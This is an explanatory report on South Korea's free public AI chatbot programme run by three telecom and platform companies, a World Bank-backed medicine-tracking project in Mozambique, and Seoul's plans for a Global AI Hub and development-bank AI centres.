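SK Telecom's design does the most for people who are not online much. They will be able to call or text a set number without installing anything. According to *전화·포털·카톡 ‘AI비서’ 3사 승부… 개인정보·안전성 관건* (최 and 윤, 2026), the company is also developing a way to issue 83 kinds of official certificate and wants its AI to phone shops and public offices for users. Kakao can rely on people's habit of using KakaoTalk, which has 49 million users (박, 2026, *SKT '수요'·KT '이음'·카카오 '편리'…모두의 AI 개발 시동*). KT's partners, which include a fashion retailer, a property site and the public education broadcaster, together have more than 60 million users. That is more than South Korea's population, so the total must count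 many people more than once.

The ministry requires at least half of the AI in each service to be Korean, and at least 30 percent to come from Korean companies other than the operator. It allows foreign models only for functions that domestic ones cannot perform well enough. AI for Everyone is therefore an industrial policy as well as a social one. It gives Korean model makers users and a reason to improve, but where a Korean model is good enough, the public gets that model even if a foreign one is better.

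The government is giving the three groups a total of 512 Nvidia B200 chips for 2026. It will pay part of the services' running costs from 2027, but as of August it had not said how much or how.

If all 23 million existing users switched to the new services and each asked ten questions a day, every chip would have to answer an average of about five questions a second, and more at busy times. That is demanding but probably achievable if the answers are short. Agents would need much more computing power, because one request can take an agent dozens of steps. The companies can add more chips at their own expense.

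유 (2026) reports in *SKT·KT·카카오 '모두의 AI' 베타 돌입···전화·검색·카톡으로 승부수* that closed testing of the services began on 16 October. They were still in closed testing in early December, and only people connected with the project had tried them. Bae told the cabinet on 1 December that the programme might not be complete until the end of 2027, according to 송 (2026) in *대국민 AI 서비스 '모두의 AI' 15일 출시…'유료 버전의 90% 성능 도달'*.

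The first version will be more modest than the July plan, which had public-service agents starting in 2026. A general chatbot will now come first, and most of the specialised agents, including one for booking trains, will follow in 2027. The chatbot will help with government business such as tax, according to AsiaOne's *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says* (2026).

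### Objections and the government's replies

Doubts about the cost arose within days of the announcement. Nam (2026), in *'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions*, pointed to uncertainty about how efficient the Korean models would be and what unlimited use would cost. The ministry replies that public money will cover part of the cost and paid extras will bring in revenue. But Kim Yong-beom wants the state to "step back" once the market works, and AI companies everywhere are still looking for a dependable way to make money from free users. If the extras sell badly, the companies will still have to provide a free service but will have little reason to make it good.

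President Lee raised much the same problem on 1 December. He told the cabinet that companies have no reason to work hard if they keep receiving a fixed sum for running a service. He also thought people would treat a free service as worthless. He asked for a way to charge without creating a burden, and suggested giving people vouchers so that the companies would have to compete. 최 (2026), in *李 “무료 반대”…15일 첫선 '모두의 AI' 구독료, 지역화폐로 환급될까*, expects the government to discuss refunding the fee or more in local currency, a method Lee used in Gyeonggi.

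At the same meeting, Bae still described free use of a service close to paid quality as the programme's main advantage. 이데일리's *'모두의 AI' 15일 출격…바우처·데이터 배당 검토* (2026) also describes the service as free, with vouchers under review. The service will therefore probably be free at launch, but the government has not yet decided what happens later.

Vouchers have merit because they would pay companies for users who chose them. A fee with a refund is a worse idea because it costs the state at least as much as providing the service for free and adds a payment step, which is most likely to deter the older people SK Telecom hopes to reach by phone.

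Poor quality is the objection most likely to decide whether people use the services. Kim Dong-hwan, who heads the Korean AI company 42Maru, said in August that domestic models were not yet good enough to compete with foreign ones, citing benchmarks and users' assessments. Bae responded in December that AI for Everyone had reached 90 percent of the performance of foreign paid services.

Outsiders can't judge that figure without knowing which tests and rival models it is based on. A system can average 90 percent of a rival's score and still fail at the hard tasks people pay for. But most Korean users don't pay, so the relevant comparison for them is with the free foreign versions. If Bae's figure is even roughly right, the Korean services could be better than what 21 million people use now, though they will have to keep improving as foreign companies improve their free versions.

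Choosing three large companies may also be unfair to their rivals, who must compete without the public chips and money that will help the three win customers for their premium services. The ministry did hold an open contest, and the 30 percent rule passes some of the benefit to smaller model makers. The ministry also plans to open the platform to agents from outside companies. But at the applicants' request, it did not publish their scores or rankings, so outsiders cannot check whether the best plans won.

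Naver is the most awkward absence from the programme, because it runs the country's largest mobile platform and has its own model, HyperCLOVA X. The company said it wanted to focus on its existing AI business. According to Nam's August report, it was reportedly worried about the tight schedule and the duty to use other companies' models, and expected little return. The government had also dropped Naver from its national model project in January over doubts about the independence of the model's data. Koreans who use Naver's free AI will get nothing extra from the programme unless they switch.

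Privacy becomes a bigger concern as the services do more. A chatbot that explains tax rules needs little personal information, but SK Telecom wants to use people's health records to suggest treatment and book hospital visits. KT plans to store each user's interests, schedule and unfinished tasks, with the user's consent. The science ministry is negotiating with other ministries over public data, and the agency in charge of the project is discussing privacy protection and safeguards with the companies. Telecompaper's *Korea outlines plans for 'AI for Everyone' services* also lists privacy and security measures among the ministry's preparations. An industry source quoted by 최 and 윤 argues that domestic services are more trustworthy because the data stays under Korean control. Korean control helps protect the data from foreign companies and governments, but not from misuse or leaks within South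 Korea.

Lee's proposal for a "data dividend" made the privacy problem harder. People who use the services more would receive larger rewards, because their use improves the AI. He compared users to the fans who helped make BTS successful. The proposal would reward users for a valuable contribution that most chatbot companies do not pay for. But it would also pay people to share more about themselves, which will tempt those who need money most. It is not a basic income, because the largest rewards would go to the heaviest users, and the people whom AI for Everyone has failed to reach would receive nothing.

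### Whether a free service amounts to a right

A right normally gives a person an enforceable claim against somebody. Kim Yong-beom's post makes the state responsible for access but gives citizens no way to enforce that responsibility. It is an adviser's statement of policy, which a later government could drop without changing any law. The companies have a firmer duty to keep essential functions free, but that duty is part of a government project, and its value depends on which functions count as essential. A company could keep basic chat free and reserve its best model for paying users.

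South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is separate from this policy and does not entitle anyone to a free chatbot. "Basic" here means that it is a framework law. It promotes the AI industry and requires companies, among other things, to tell people when they are dealing with AI and to manage the risks of systems used in sensitive areas.

Calling AI a right may still have some effect, because politicians find it harder to cut something they have described that way. Bae has compared AI to electricity, as basic infrastructure that every citizen should be able to afford without worrying about the bill, according to a Financial Times report summarised by 金融界. This differs slightly from what the government promised in July, because people pay for electricity. A public duty to supply everyone at an affordable price is easier to sustain than unlimited free use, and it is closer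 to what Lee asked for in December.

### Whether South Korea can afford to slow down

On 16 September 2026 Bae joined the international debate about how fast countries should develop AI, saying that South Korea could not slow down now. He saw a fundamental difference between a leading country that chooses to slow down and one that is still catching up while trying to create new markets. 凤凰网's *韩国副总理：不能放缓AI发展 将尽全力推进AI技术* (2026) reports him saying that South Korea would move "faster" but also "more safely". The government aims to make the country a true top-three AI power.

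This is partly right. By Bae's own estimate, Korean services are somewhat behind the best foreign ones. If only South Korea stopped, others would still build the most dangerous systems, and the country would depend more on them. Its domestic programme would also suffer, because Korean users would gradually return to foreign chatbots.

The safety case against Bae is that a system's danger depends on what it can do and whether people can control it, even if its maker ranks fourth. A country that is catching up reaches the same capabilities a little later, perhaps with less experience of controlling them. Almost any country could also use his argument, because every country but the leader is catching up, and the leader can point to the others as a reason not to stop. If all of them accept it, nobody slows down. Bae's version has a further weakness, since if his policy succeeds and South Korea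 becomes a top-three power, it can no longer use being behind as an excuse for not being careful.

This argument is a good reason not to stop alone, but a poor reason to reject an agreed slowdown. The right to AI doesn't depend on it either, because AI for Everyone will launch with existing models, and the government could widen access to them while taking more time over the next generation. The services will start with chatbots and add agents in stages, partly because of concern about the side effects of agents. This delay is the most concrete sign so far of what "more safely" might mean.

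### What other countries could copy

Other countries could copy some of the design. An AI service that answers ordinary phone calls and texts suits any country where people have phones but little mobile data, and the Ghanaian mathematics tutor shows that such a service can work. Governments could also copy the scoring, which rewards reach, preferably with extra points for reaching people who have never used AI. A rule that essential functions stay free after the subsidy ends is easy to write into a contract, though a small country may struggle to enforce it against a foreign supplier.

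Other parts depend on what South Korea spent decades building. KakaoTalk reaches nearly everyone and belongs to a Korean company, so the government can negotiate terms with it. In much of Africa and Latin America, the equivalent is WhatsApp, which belongs to Meta. An agent can issue 83 kinds of certificate only because the state keeps the underlying records in digital form and citizens can prove who they are online. Many poorer governments have scattered records and are not ready to offer such a service.

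Developing countries don't need to build their own large models, because they can adapt ones that others have released. Few could produce anything like SK Telecom's A.X K2, which has 688 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. The lasting expense is running a service for millions of people. South Korea can pay for this from a large tax base, yet its president still worries about giving the service away. If a government with little revenue promised unlimited free use, its costs would rise as more people used the service, so it would be safer to start with a capped service for schools, clinics or farmers.

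Korean aid officials also have no results to show yet. The first figures on public use cannot be available until after 15 December, and most of the agents that would be most useful to an understaffed government are due in 2027.

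## The World Bank's AI centre in Seoul and its first project

South Korea wants six development banks to run AI centres in the country, but officials have so far reported only one as open. That centre, the Korea–World Bank Group Global Digital Knowledge Center, opened in Seoul on 1 December 2025. By October 2026, the Korean-financed fund that works alongside it had approved its first project, which would extend a medicine-tracking system used in Mozambique to neighbouring countries. Much of the project consists of barcodes and stocktaking, to which AI is added.

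### What the centre does

The centre mainly offers advice, and the World Bank calls it its only digital think tank. A World Bank brief (2025) lists four kinds of work: studies and policy guides, training for officials, meetings between governments, companies and researchers, and competitive "innovation grants" for pilot projects that could later grow. A ministry that wanted to put its land records online might get a review of its current systems and a course for its staff, but it would probably have to find the money for the full system elsewhere.

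The World Bank hosts the centre, so it presumably employs the staff. They will work closely with Korean digital agencies and firms, according to the World Bank's *New Korea-based Center to Promote Innovation, Job Creation and Inclusive Digital Growth* (2025). Neither that statement nor the brief gives a budget or staff numbers. South Korea pays into the fund and has supported the bank's office in the country since 2013, so it probably covers much of the centre's cost.

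Korean officials have given two reasons for wanting the centre. At the opening, Choi Ji-young of the finance ministry said that digital industry had helped South Korea avoid the "middle-income trap", in which a country stops catching up before it becomes rich, and that the ministry wanted to share this experience through the bank. In April 2026 Koo Yun-cheol, then finance minister, told the bank's president that he wanted the planned hub, which includes the centre, to help Korean AI technology and businesses expand worldwide, Asia Business Daily (2026) reported. The two men also discussed blockchain projects and a campus where young people from developing countries could study AI in South Korea.

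These aims are compatible as long as the country being helped needs a Korean product. When it doesn't, the centre's value depends on whether its staff can recommend an Indian or Kenyan product instead. The bank's control over the centre should make that easier, but the centre's close work with Korean firms will make it harder.

### How a request becomes a project

The bank does not seem to have published rules for the new fund, so older Korean funds at the bank are the best guide. The largest is the Korea–World Bank Partnership Facility, which the Korean finance ministry funds. It issues calls for proposals, and the bank's "task teams", the staff who prepare projects with governments, use it heavily. The World Bank's *KWPF 10 year Retrospective Brochure* says these teams value its flexibility and its funding for preparation and for testing whether an idea works. Its grants are small. The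 World Bank lists, for example, $250,000 for a study of college education and jobs in Bangladesh, $400,000 for government cloud computing plans, and $600,000 for youth animation in Jamaica.

If the new fund works the same way, a health ministry would first tell the bank's team in its country what it needs. The team would write a proposal, perhaps with the centre's help in finding a Korean agency or company. The proposal would compete with others for a grant, which the bank would supervise. If the pilot went well, the government could borrow from the bank or another lender to extend it.

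The last step matters most to a donor that also wants to export. The World Bank's *Green energy solutions for digital connectivity and services in underserved communities* describes a Korean-funded grant from 2023 that supports two lending projects already under way, one in Mozambique and one in Madagascar. A small grant like this can influence how a government spends a much larger loan. Companies from most countries can normally bid for contracts under World Bank loans, but a Korean firm that had already built the pilot would know the ministry, the data and the staff better than its rivals.

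The medicine project may not have started with a request. 서's account begins with an existing system, built with Korean companies' technology, and describes a plan to spread it. A neighbouring government may have asked for it, but nobody has publicly named one. This is a reasonable way to choose a project, because a system that works in one poor country is more likely to work in another than an untested one. But it makes it more important for each new country to check that medicine tracking is what its health service needs most.

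### The fund and the billion people

The South Korean government doesn't appear to have published the size of the fund, the cost of the medicine project or the names of any other approved projects. That makes it hard to judge finance minister Lee Hyoung-il's claim that Korean efforts contribute to the World Bank's target of reaching a billion people by 2030.

The target in the World Bank's *Digital and AI* (2026) is for 600 million people to use broadband internet and, it seems, for another 400 million to use digital services. The bank counts 2.2 billion people who do not use the internet. If all 600 million came from that group, the bank would have to bring more than a quarter of it online in about four years. IANS's *World Bank unveils first digital strategy* (2026) reports that the bank launched its first digital strategy on the day of Lee's speech, and that the strategy covers affordable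 devices and skills as well as connections.

The bank's digital lending portfolio is $6 billion, or $6 each for a billion people. Every $10 million in the Korean fund would add one cent per person. A grant of $600,000, the largest in the examples from the older fund, comes to six hundredths of a cent per person.

The effect of $6 depends on how it is spent. It pays for roughly one month of basic mobile data in a very poor country where the average income is $100 a month. It would cover one pupil's full eight months with the AI mathematics tutor in Ghana. The average leaves out spending by phone companies and their customers, which pays for most networks. A new law that lets a second mobile company into a market could connect millions of people at almost no cost to the bank. Some of the $6 billion will go to work that has little to do with the target.

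The Korean fund is far too small to pay for people's access, unless it is many times larger than its predecessors. Its influence will have to come from pilots that governments and lenders choose to copy. This calculation can't be used to estimate how many people the fund will help.

The total will also depend on how the bank counts people. A woman who collects malaria tablets from a clinic may benefit from medicine tracking without using a phone. If the bank counts her as a user of a digital service, one national system could add millions of people to the total, but the fund's first project will add very few if the bank counts only people who use a service themselves.

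### How the tracking works

Tracking starts with giving each box of medicine its own serial number, because an ordinary barcode is the same on every box of the same product. South Korea already requires unique identifiers on all medicines sold in the country, and these follow global standards, according to *Pharmaceutical serialisation and traceability system in Korea* by GS1, the organisation that sets the standards for grocery barcodes.

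Mozambique puts the identifier on a seal. President Daniel Chapo announced a national system in July 2025 and said the seal would stay with a medicine from manufacture to patient. This is difficult for a country that imports most of its medicines. In the same speech, Chapo said about 90 percent of the medicines and health products Africa consumes come from other continents, according to AIM's *Africa excessively dependent on imported medicines says Chapo* (2025). Either foreign factories must add a special seal for a fairly small market, or importers must add it when the goods arrive. If importers add it, tracking only begins at the port, and a fake that entered the shipment earlier could receive a genuine seal.

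**Scanning along the supply chain.** Each time a box changes hands, one worker scans it out and the next scans it in. Warehouses usually save time by giving each carton its own code and linking that code to the boxes inside. Suppose the central store scans out 1,000 malaria treatments and a district hospital scans in 940. Managers then know that 60 disappeared on that journey, and when. They don't know who took them, and they won't know about the loss if a hospital clerk simply copies the number from the delivery note.

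The final scan is probably the hardest to get right. A nurse with a long queue, no signal and a flat phone battery will hand over the medicine without scanning it, and the system will still list it as in stock, so staff have to keep counting. allAfrica's *Mozambique* (2026) reports that the country's health minister, Ussene Isse, told chief nurses and clinical directors to check stock at shift changes, down to individual pairs of surgical gloves.

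One of the new project's additions would be AI to detect suspicious transactions. Simple rules can already catch some problems. If the same serial number appears in two towns on the same morning, somebody has probably copied a seal. If a number was never issued, the seal is fake. By learning what is normal for each place and season, AI could look for less obvious patterns, such as a clinic whose orders rise every time a certain driver makes the delivery.

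Rare crimes are hard to detect without accusing many honest people. Suppose a country records a million transactions a month and 1,000 of them are fraudulent. A detector that catches 90 percent of the frauds and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest transactions would produce 900 correct alerts and 9,990 false ones, so only about one alert in twelve would be right. Investigators could start with the largest losses, but a country without enough investigators would gain little from a better detector. A disease outbreak can also look like theft, because a clinic suddenly asks for far more medicine than usual. Alerts should therefore lead to a phone call or a visit before anyone stops a delivery.

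**Forecasting demand.** The same records can help managers decide how much to order. If a clinic ran out last month, the amount it gave out understates how much patients needed. For example, a clinic that gave out 300 treatments in 20 days and then had none for 10 days was using 15 a day, so patients would probably have needed 450 over the month. Ordering only 300 for the next month would cause another shortage.

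If new stock takes two months to arrive, the clinic needs 900 treatments for that period, plus a reserve of perhaps 225 in case demand rises or the delivery is late. With 400 on the shelf and none on order, it should request 725. AI can improve the estimate of 450 treatments a month by taking account of rainfall, school holidays or cases in nearby districts. The rest is arithmetic, which gives the right order only if the stock count of 400 is correct.

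Forecasting may be the most useful part of the project for patients. Mozambique's public health facilities have chronic shortages, allAfrica reported in September 2026, and better forecasts would help even if no medicine were stolen. Forecasts can't make up for a lack of money, but they help officials distribute medicine more fairly when a country can afford only half of what it needs.

### Bad medicines and what tracking can do about them

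A falsified medicine is deliberately misrepresented, for example chalk in a box labelled as an antibiotic. A substandard medicine comes from a legal manufacturer but fails to meet quality standards, perhaps because the factory made a mistake or a warehouse got too hot. Both can leave an infection untreated, and a weak dose can also help germs become resistant to the drug.

Africa accounted for 42 percent of the incidents of false and counterfeit medicines known to the World Health Organization (WHO) between 2013 and 2017, according to Chapo. That is far more than its share of the world's population, but the figure covers only reported cases. Chapo also cited an estimate by the UN Office on Drugs and Crime that such medicines cause about 500,000 deaths a year in sub-Saharan Africa, including 267,000 from malaria drugs and 169,000 from antibiotics.

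The malaria figure is more believable as an upper limit than as a best guess, though even a tenth of it would be a serious problem. The full figure would mean that bad medicines cause nearly half of the roughly 600,000 malaria deaths that WHO estimates occur worldwide each year. Nobody counts deaths from bad medicines directly, so researchers estimate them from the share of bad medicines in samples and from assumptions about what happens to patients who take them.

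Tracking works best against theft and against copies of packs that should carry a seal. It does much less against substandard medicines, because a bad batch from a legal factory has real serial numbers. Laboratory testing is still needed to discover the fault, after which tracking could help officials find and recall the batch.

Medicines that never enter the legal supply chain are another gap. In August 2026 Mozambique's regulator seized unlabelled medicines and unidentified liquids from a private clinic in the capital, Maputo, and allAfrica cites reports that the clinic was giving the liquids to patients. Club of Mozambique reports that the regulator seized more than 50 million pharmaceutical products over one twelve-month period, most from markets and other unauthorised places. Chapo said the system would register even a smuggled medicine and show where it was, but it could do so only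 if the pack had a seal and somebody scanned it.

Seals can still help with smuggled goods if nearly every legal medicine has one, because inspectors and patients can then treat a missing seal as a warning. Until then, a missing seal means little. The benefits may therefore come late, and an evaluation done before the system is complete could underestimate how useful tracking is.

There is little evidence yet that tracking reduces bad medicines in countries like Mozambique. GS1 reports that South Korea's rules have brought "many benefits" for traceability and patient safety, but gives no before-and-after figures. Even if figures showed that tracking worked in South Korea, they would be only a rough guide for those countries, since South Korean pharmacies have reliable power and internet connections.

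### Results so far in Mozambique

Mozambique has announced medicine tracking more than once. In May 2025 the government said it would introduce an electronic system to prevent theft from the health service and would dismiss any employee caught stealing. Club of Mozambique then reported Chapo saying that the national system would begin on 30 July and would save the state, importers and pharmacies money by letting them all see their stocks. On 14 September 2026 the health ministry launched a seal for medicines in the public health service. The regulator's national system and the ministry's seal may be two stages of one programme, but the second launch suggests that public hospitals still lacked full tracking a year after the first.

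None of these reports names a supplier. The Korean account refers to a system already built in Mozambique with Korean technology. This may well be the system behind the seals, but no one has publicly confirmed it, so the seals' success or failure is uncertain evidence about the Korean system.

The best-documented event is a theft in December 2025, five months after Chapo's announcement, of about 844,860 malaria treatments from the central warehouse at Machava, near Maputo. By 9 January the authorities had recovered 5,100 of them, or 0.6 percent, according to Lusa's *Mozambique* (2026). They arrested warehouse employees and security guards. The theft shows how much damage insiders can do. People who control the scanners can record a false delivery as easily as a real one, unless someone outside the warehouse compares the records with what hospitals receive. The theft doesn't prove that tracking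 fails, because the stolen treatments may not have had seals.

Mozambican officials have so far reported launches, thefts and seizures, but have given no figures on whether theft, shortages or falsified medicines have fallen. If these problems do ease, it will be hard to tell why. The September launch coincided with the arrival of medicines and supplies worth $35 million, half of them financed through the World Bank, which should reduce shortages with or without scanning. A month earlier, the country's regulator had reached the third of WHO's four maturity levels, which indicates a stable and well-functioning system. allAfrica's *Mozambique Achieves Who Ml3 for 'Having Well-Functioning Regulatory System'* (2026) lists Mozambique as the tenth African country to reach that level.

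The government could separate these causes by introducing the seals province by province, in random order, and comparing the provinces that have them with those still waiting. Inspectors would buy medicines anonymously from clinics and markets, send them to a laboratory, and record how often common medicines were out of stock. This would cost little compared with a national system. The neighbouring countries are even better placed to do this because they have not started yet.

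### Supplier, data and upkeep

A country that joins the project will probably depend on one Korean supplier at first. Health workers will learn its software and records will build up in its database, so changing supplier will cost more with each year of use. Several countries using the same system could bargain together, but they would all be affected if the company failed or lost interest.

UNICEF's *Traceability and Verification System (TRVST)* describes another system, a common platform launched in 2022 that countries can use to trace medicines and check whether they are authentic. The World Bank is one of the partners, so its staff should be able to tell governments how that platform compares with the Korean one. Zambia, which borders Mozambique, has begun introducing an open-source tracking system from India, according to UNDP, the UN's development agency. Anyone may inspect and adapt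 open-source software, so a government can hire another company to maintain it. *Guinea-Bissau Rolls Out National Digital System to Ensure Pharmaceutical Traceability by 2026* (Njoya, 2025) reports that Guinea-Bissau chose an Italian company.

This variety gives buyers a choice, but it could cause problems at borders. A box sent from Mozambique to Zambia can no longer be tracked if the two systems can't read each other's codes. Common standards are the best safeguard against both problems, because they let a second supplier take over without replacing every seal. South Korea uses such standards at home, and the new project should require them too, along with the right to export all records in a usable form.

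The data is sensitive even without patients' names because it shows where valuable medicines are and when they will move, which would help thieves. If the last scan also identifies the patient, the records could reveal who takes HIV medicine. A clinic rarely needs to send a name to a national database to show that it has used a box, so the simplest protection is not to collect names. Each country should also decide who may see its records and whether a foreign supplier may use them to train AI. The Korean project has no public agreement on these points.

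Whether the system survives may depend on upkeep. Every new box needs a new seal. If a country uses 100 million boxes a year and a seal costs one cent, the seals alone cost $1 million a year, more than any of the older Korean grants mentioned above. Someone also has to replace broken scanners, hire new staff when people leave, and correct the records. A pilot grant can pay for the first year or two. After that, the money must come from the health budget, another donor, or importers, who may raise their prices.

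Fily Sissoko, the World Bank's representative, acknowledged part of this at the September launch in Maputo, saying that "technology is only transformative when institutions use it." The centre can offer training, and bank supervision gives governments somewhere to complain if the supplier performs badly, but neither pays for seals in the fifth year. Before the fund approves a grant for a neighbouring country, it could ask that government to show which budget will pay for them.

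## The planned Global AI Hub for UN agencies and development banks

The government wants the World Bank's centre to become part of a much larger Global AI Hub, a campus where UN agencies and development banks would work on AI together. Nine international organisations and five banks joined the government in announcing the plan in May 2026, and a sixth bank agreed in September to set up a centre of its own. At the end of November the hub still had no site, and the government had announced no founding agreement with the UN agencies, though Korean officials often talk about the hub as something their country has already won.

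### From an APEC centre to a UN campus

The idea predates the present government. In 2024 Lee Jae Myung, then the opposition leader, asked Cha Ji-ho, a lawmaker in his party, to work out an AI strategy. Cha had worked for Médecins Sans Frontières and knew senior UN officials. He and Kim Woo-chang, a professor at the science university KAIST, drafted a plan for an alliance of UN agencies, according to Asia Business Daily's *Fierce Competition for the AI Hub Amid Rival Bids* (2026). Kim is now the president's secretary for AI policy.

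Their opportunity came in autumn 2025, when leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) forum, a group of 21 economies around the Pacific, met in Gyeongju. The leaders' joint declaration provided for an Asia-Pacific AI Centre in South Korea, the country's first international AI body. Some members had opposed it. Kim Woo-chang then suggested that South Korea also bring in the AI work of other international organisations, and Prime Minister Kim Min-seok took charge of a task force to do this.

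The summit also produced a separate industrial policy with a confusingly similar name, the "Asia-Pacific AI hub". In July 2026 박 described the government's preparations for it. *정부, 아태 AI 특화지구 7곳 확정…지역 거점 '글로벌 실증허브'로* (이, 2026) reports that by September the government had chosen seven zones for the hub. The zones build on existing regional AI clusters and are supposed to attract foreign companies and skilled workers and to help Korean AI firms sell abroad. They have no direct connection with the UN agencies, and it is unclear whether the APEC centre will become part of the Global AI Hub.

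South Korea made its first agreement with the UN in Geneva on 17 March 2026, when Ryu Je-myung, the second vice minister of science, signed a letter of intent with six agencies: the International Labour Organization (ILO), the International Organization for Migration (IOM), the ITU, the World Health Organization (WHO), the World Food Programme (WFP) and the UN Development Programme (UNDP). Before the signing, the prime minister met the heads of the ILO, the IOM and WHO, who said they supported the plan. Diplomacy Beyond's *South Korea Signs Letter of Intent with Six UN Agencies* (2026) notes that the letter is not binding.

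On 21 May the government held a ceremony in Seoul to declare its "vision" for the hub. The six agencies attended, along with the UN's environment programme (UNEP), refugee agency (UNHCR) and children's fund (UNICEF). Digital Today also lists five development banks: the World Bank, the Asian Development Bank, the Inter-American Development Bank, the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD) and the Central American Bank for Economic Integration.

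Reports disagree about how many organisations signed letters. In November 헤럴드경제 put the number at nine, while most accounts give six. The other three may have signed between March and May, or the newspaper may have combined the letter with the declaration. The difference matters little because such letters are not binding.

### What the hub would do and who would run it

Under the plan announced in May, the hub would have three tasks. It would promote the use of AI in developing countries by writing technical standards and guidelines. It would arrange for organisations and countries to share data, models and trial results. It would also develop and test its own AI tools.

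Sharing could help UN agencies respond to a flood, for example. WFP needs to know where people will run short of food, IOM where they will go, WHO which diseases will spread, and UNICEF which schools have closed. All four would start from much the same satellite images, population maps and weather forecasts. One team could prepare these for all four and keep them up to date, and each agency could add what it needs.

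The Korean negotiators proposed that the agencies first build a common AI platform, with a shared group of specialists, and that each then apply it to its own projects. This order makes sense because the agencies' least controversial needs, such as secure computing, translation and document search, are also the ones they most have in common.

A core of resident staff from the international organisations would work on the campus alongside people from governments, development banks, universities and companies. In May the government was still negotiating with the UN about how many staff the agencies would send and what share would be Korean. Hiring more Koreans would give the host country more jobs and make contact with local engineers easier. But if most of the staff were Korean, other governments would have reason to see the hub as a Korean institution rather than an international one. Recruiting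 abroad may also be difficult, since officials admitted that American and European staff preferred to stay in Western countries.

The March letter left the hub's governance, structure and funding to later talks. The participants agreed in May to draw up a plan in phases through working groups. South Korea's science ministry deals with the UN agencies and will choose the site, while its finance ministry deals with the banks. Officials have said little about how much influence developing countries would have over the hub, which is supposed to serve them.

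Each way of running the hub has drawbacks. One agency could manage it for the rest, which would be simple but might leave the other eight with little reason to send their best people. A joint board of nine agencies would be fairer but slow. The quickest option would be for South Korea to set up its own foundation and offer the agencies desks, but the government would then control the budget of a body that writes guidelines for other countries, some of which buy from Korean companies.

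South Korea will probably pay for the building and most of the early running costs. The hub came about when the United States had suspended funding to the UN, so agencies had good reason to welcome a government offering staff, computing and office space. In May, officials were discussing what to include in the 2027 budget. The only money reported for the campus itself is 500 million won, well under half a million dollars, from an extra budget that parliament passed in April. 박 reports that this money is for choosing the site.

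### How UN projects would become bank loans

In May, Koo Yun-cheol, then finance minister, said the UN agencies would run the Global AI Hub and the development banks would have their own AI hub, which could provide finance. Linking the two hubs would make it possible to find out what countries need, develop and test a model, and then pay for its wider use.

Suppose WHO learns from several health ministries that they have too few specialists to read chest X-rays for tuberculosis. Engineers at the hub adapt a model and test it in ten clinics in two countries. If it works, one of the ministries asks the African Development Bank for a loan to equip 500 clinics, and the bank's centre in South Korea helps prepare the project. This addresses a weakness in aid by linking UN agencies, which often know what people need but have little money to expand a successful trial, with banks that can lend large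 sums but need well-prepared projects.

A shared campus can't solve some of the problems with this path. A country's finance ministry decides what to borrow for, and it may prefer to fund a road. The bank's board also has to approve the loan. The hub would also need money for independent tests that could show a tool doesn't work, and nobody involved will be eager to pay for them if a Korean company built the tool and a loan is already in preparation.

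Some of the hub's supporters expect it to help Korean business. Cha told Asia Business Daily that designing global standards with the UN "will create opportunities for Korean AI companies." Standards can do this fairly, by making it easier to sell any good product in many countries, or unfairly, by turning existing features of Korean products into requirements. Publishing drafts and inviting comments from foreign suppliers and buyers would make unfair standards less likely.

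Kim Dong-hwan, the head of the AI company 42Maru, wants the hub to be more closely connected to Korean industry. He wrote in July that without such ties it would probably end up as a diplomatic symbol. He called for rules that let Korean firms and research institutes carry out the hub's public projects, and for a separate route into the international public market for them. His own company could benefit from this. He has a point about the need for engineers, because agencies that only hold meetings in South Korea will build very little. But a special route for Korean firms would be hard to reconcile with the open competition through which UN agencies and development banks normally buy. It would also weaken one of the government's best arguments for the site, that countries can share data in South Korea without depending on the United States or China.

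### The six banks and what they have signed

In his October speech, finance minister Lee Hyoung-il said he wanted six banks' centres in South Korea. Neither press account of the speech names the banks, but they are almost certainly the five from the May declaration and the African Development Bank, which signed its letter in September.

| Bank | Document and date | Money | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
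| World Bank | Launched 1 December 2025 | Korean-financed fund for AI and digital projects | Advice, training and pilot grants | Open |
| Asian Development Bank | Memorandum, 3 May 2026; trust fund agreement, 11 November 2026 | Korean trust fund | Add AI to development projects and train officials | Still to be set up |
| Inter-American Development Bank | Letter of intent, 27 October 2025; memorandum, April 2026 | Part of $20 million in new grants | Apply Korean technology to Latin American needs | Due to open in 2027 |
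| African Development Bank | Letter of intent, 9 September 2026 | Korean public and private funding, amount not given | Support the development, use and financing of AI in Africa | Agreed in principle |
| EBRD | Joint declaration, 21 May 2026 | None announced | Reportedly to involve Koreans more in the bank's projects | Reported plan |
| Central American Bank for Economic Integration | Joint declaration, 21 May 2026 | None announced | None announced | Interest only |

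The Asian Development Bank's planned centre has the firmest backing after the World Bank's. Koo signed the memorandum for a Center for AI Innovation and Development at the bank's annual meeting in Samarkand, Uzbekistan. The centre would help staff build AI into aid projects and help developing countries improve their AI skills, according to Asia Business Daily's *Koo Yooncheol Signs MOU with ADB to Establish AI Innovation Center* (2026). That article mistakenly names the bank's former president as the current one. The Investor correctly names Masato Kanda.

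Six months later the two sides signed an agreement for a Korean trust fund, which will help to run the centre and pay for AI projects. *韓·ADB, AI 신탁기금 공여 협정...한국 들어설 AI센터 운영 지원* (오, 2026) describes the centre as yet to be set up in South Korea, so it had not opened by 11 November. The agreement still goes further than the memorandum, because a donor that signs a trust fund agreement normally commits to paying.

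Ilan Goldfajn, president of the **Inter-American Development Bank** (IDB), signed the letter of intent with Koo in Seoul. The hub would be the first of its kind in the IDB Group and would work on areas including farming, energy and food production. IDB lists $20 million in new grants for technology and innovation, "including the launch of the AI Hub", so the hub will get only part of that money.

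The package also includes much larger sums, among them $300 million for financing private projects jointly with the Export-Import Bank of Korea. South Korea also offered to guarantee some of the development bank's lending. It would bear the loss if a borrower failed to repay a guaranteed loan, so the bank can set aside less capital and lend more. The bank expects this to raise its lending capacity by three to four times the sum guaranteed. The new loans could go to fields such as AI, energy and critical minerals, where the bank's strategy matches Korean priorities.

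This gives South Korea influence it could not get by voting. It owns 0.004 percent of the bank, according to The Korea Times' *IDB Group to set up AI hub in Seoul* (2025). The finance ministry was open about wanting market access in return. In the release from 기획재정부, Koo said the hub would greatly help Korean companies enter the Latin American market.

Both the Asian and the Inter-American agreements cover minerals. Latin America has two-thirds of the world's reserves of lithium, which South Korea needs for its battery industry. In Samarkand, Koo and the Asian Development Bank also agreed to cooperate on mineral supplies, and the Export-Import Bank of Korea signed a separate memorandum to support minerals projects. The AI centres are therefore part of a wider exchange, and the government might judge them partly by what they do for South Korea's supply of lithium and copper.

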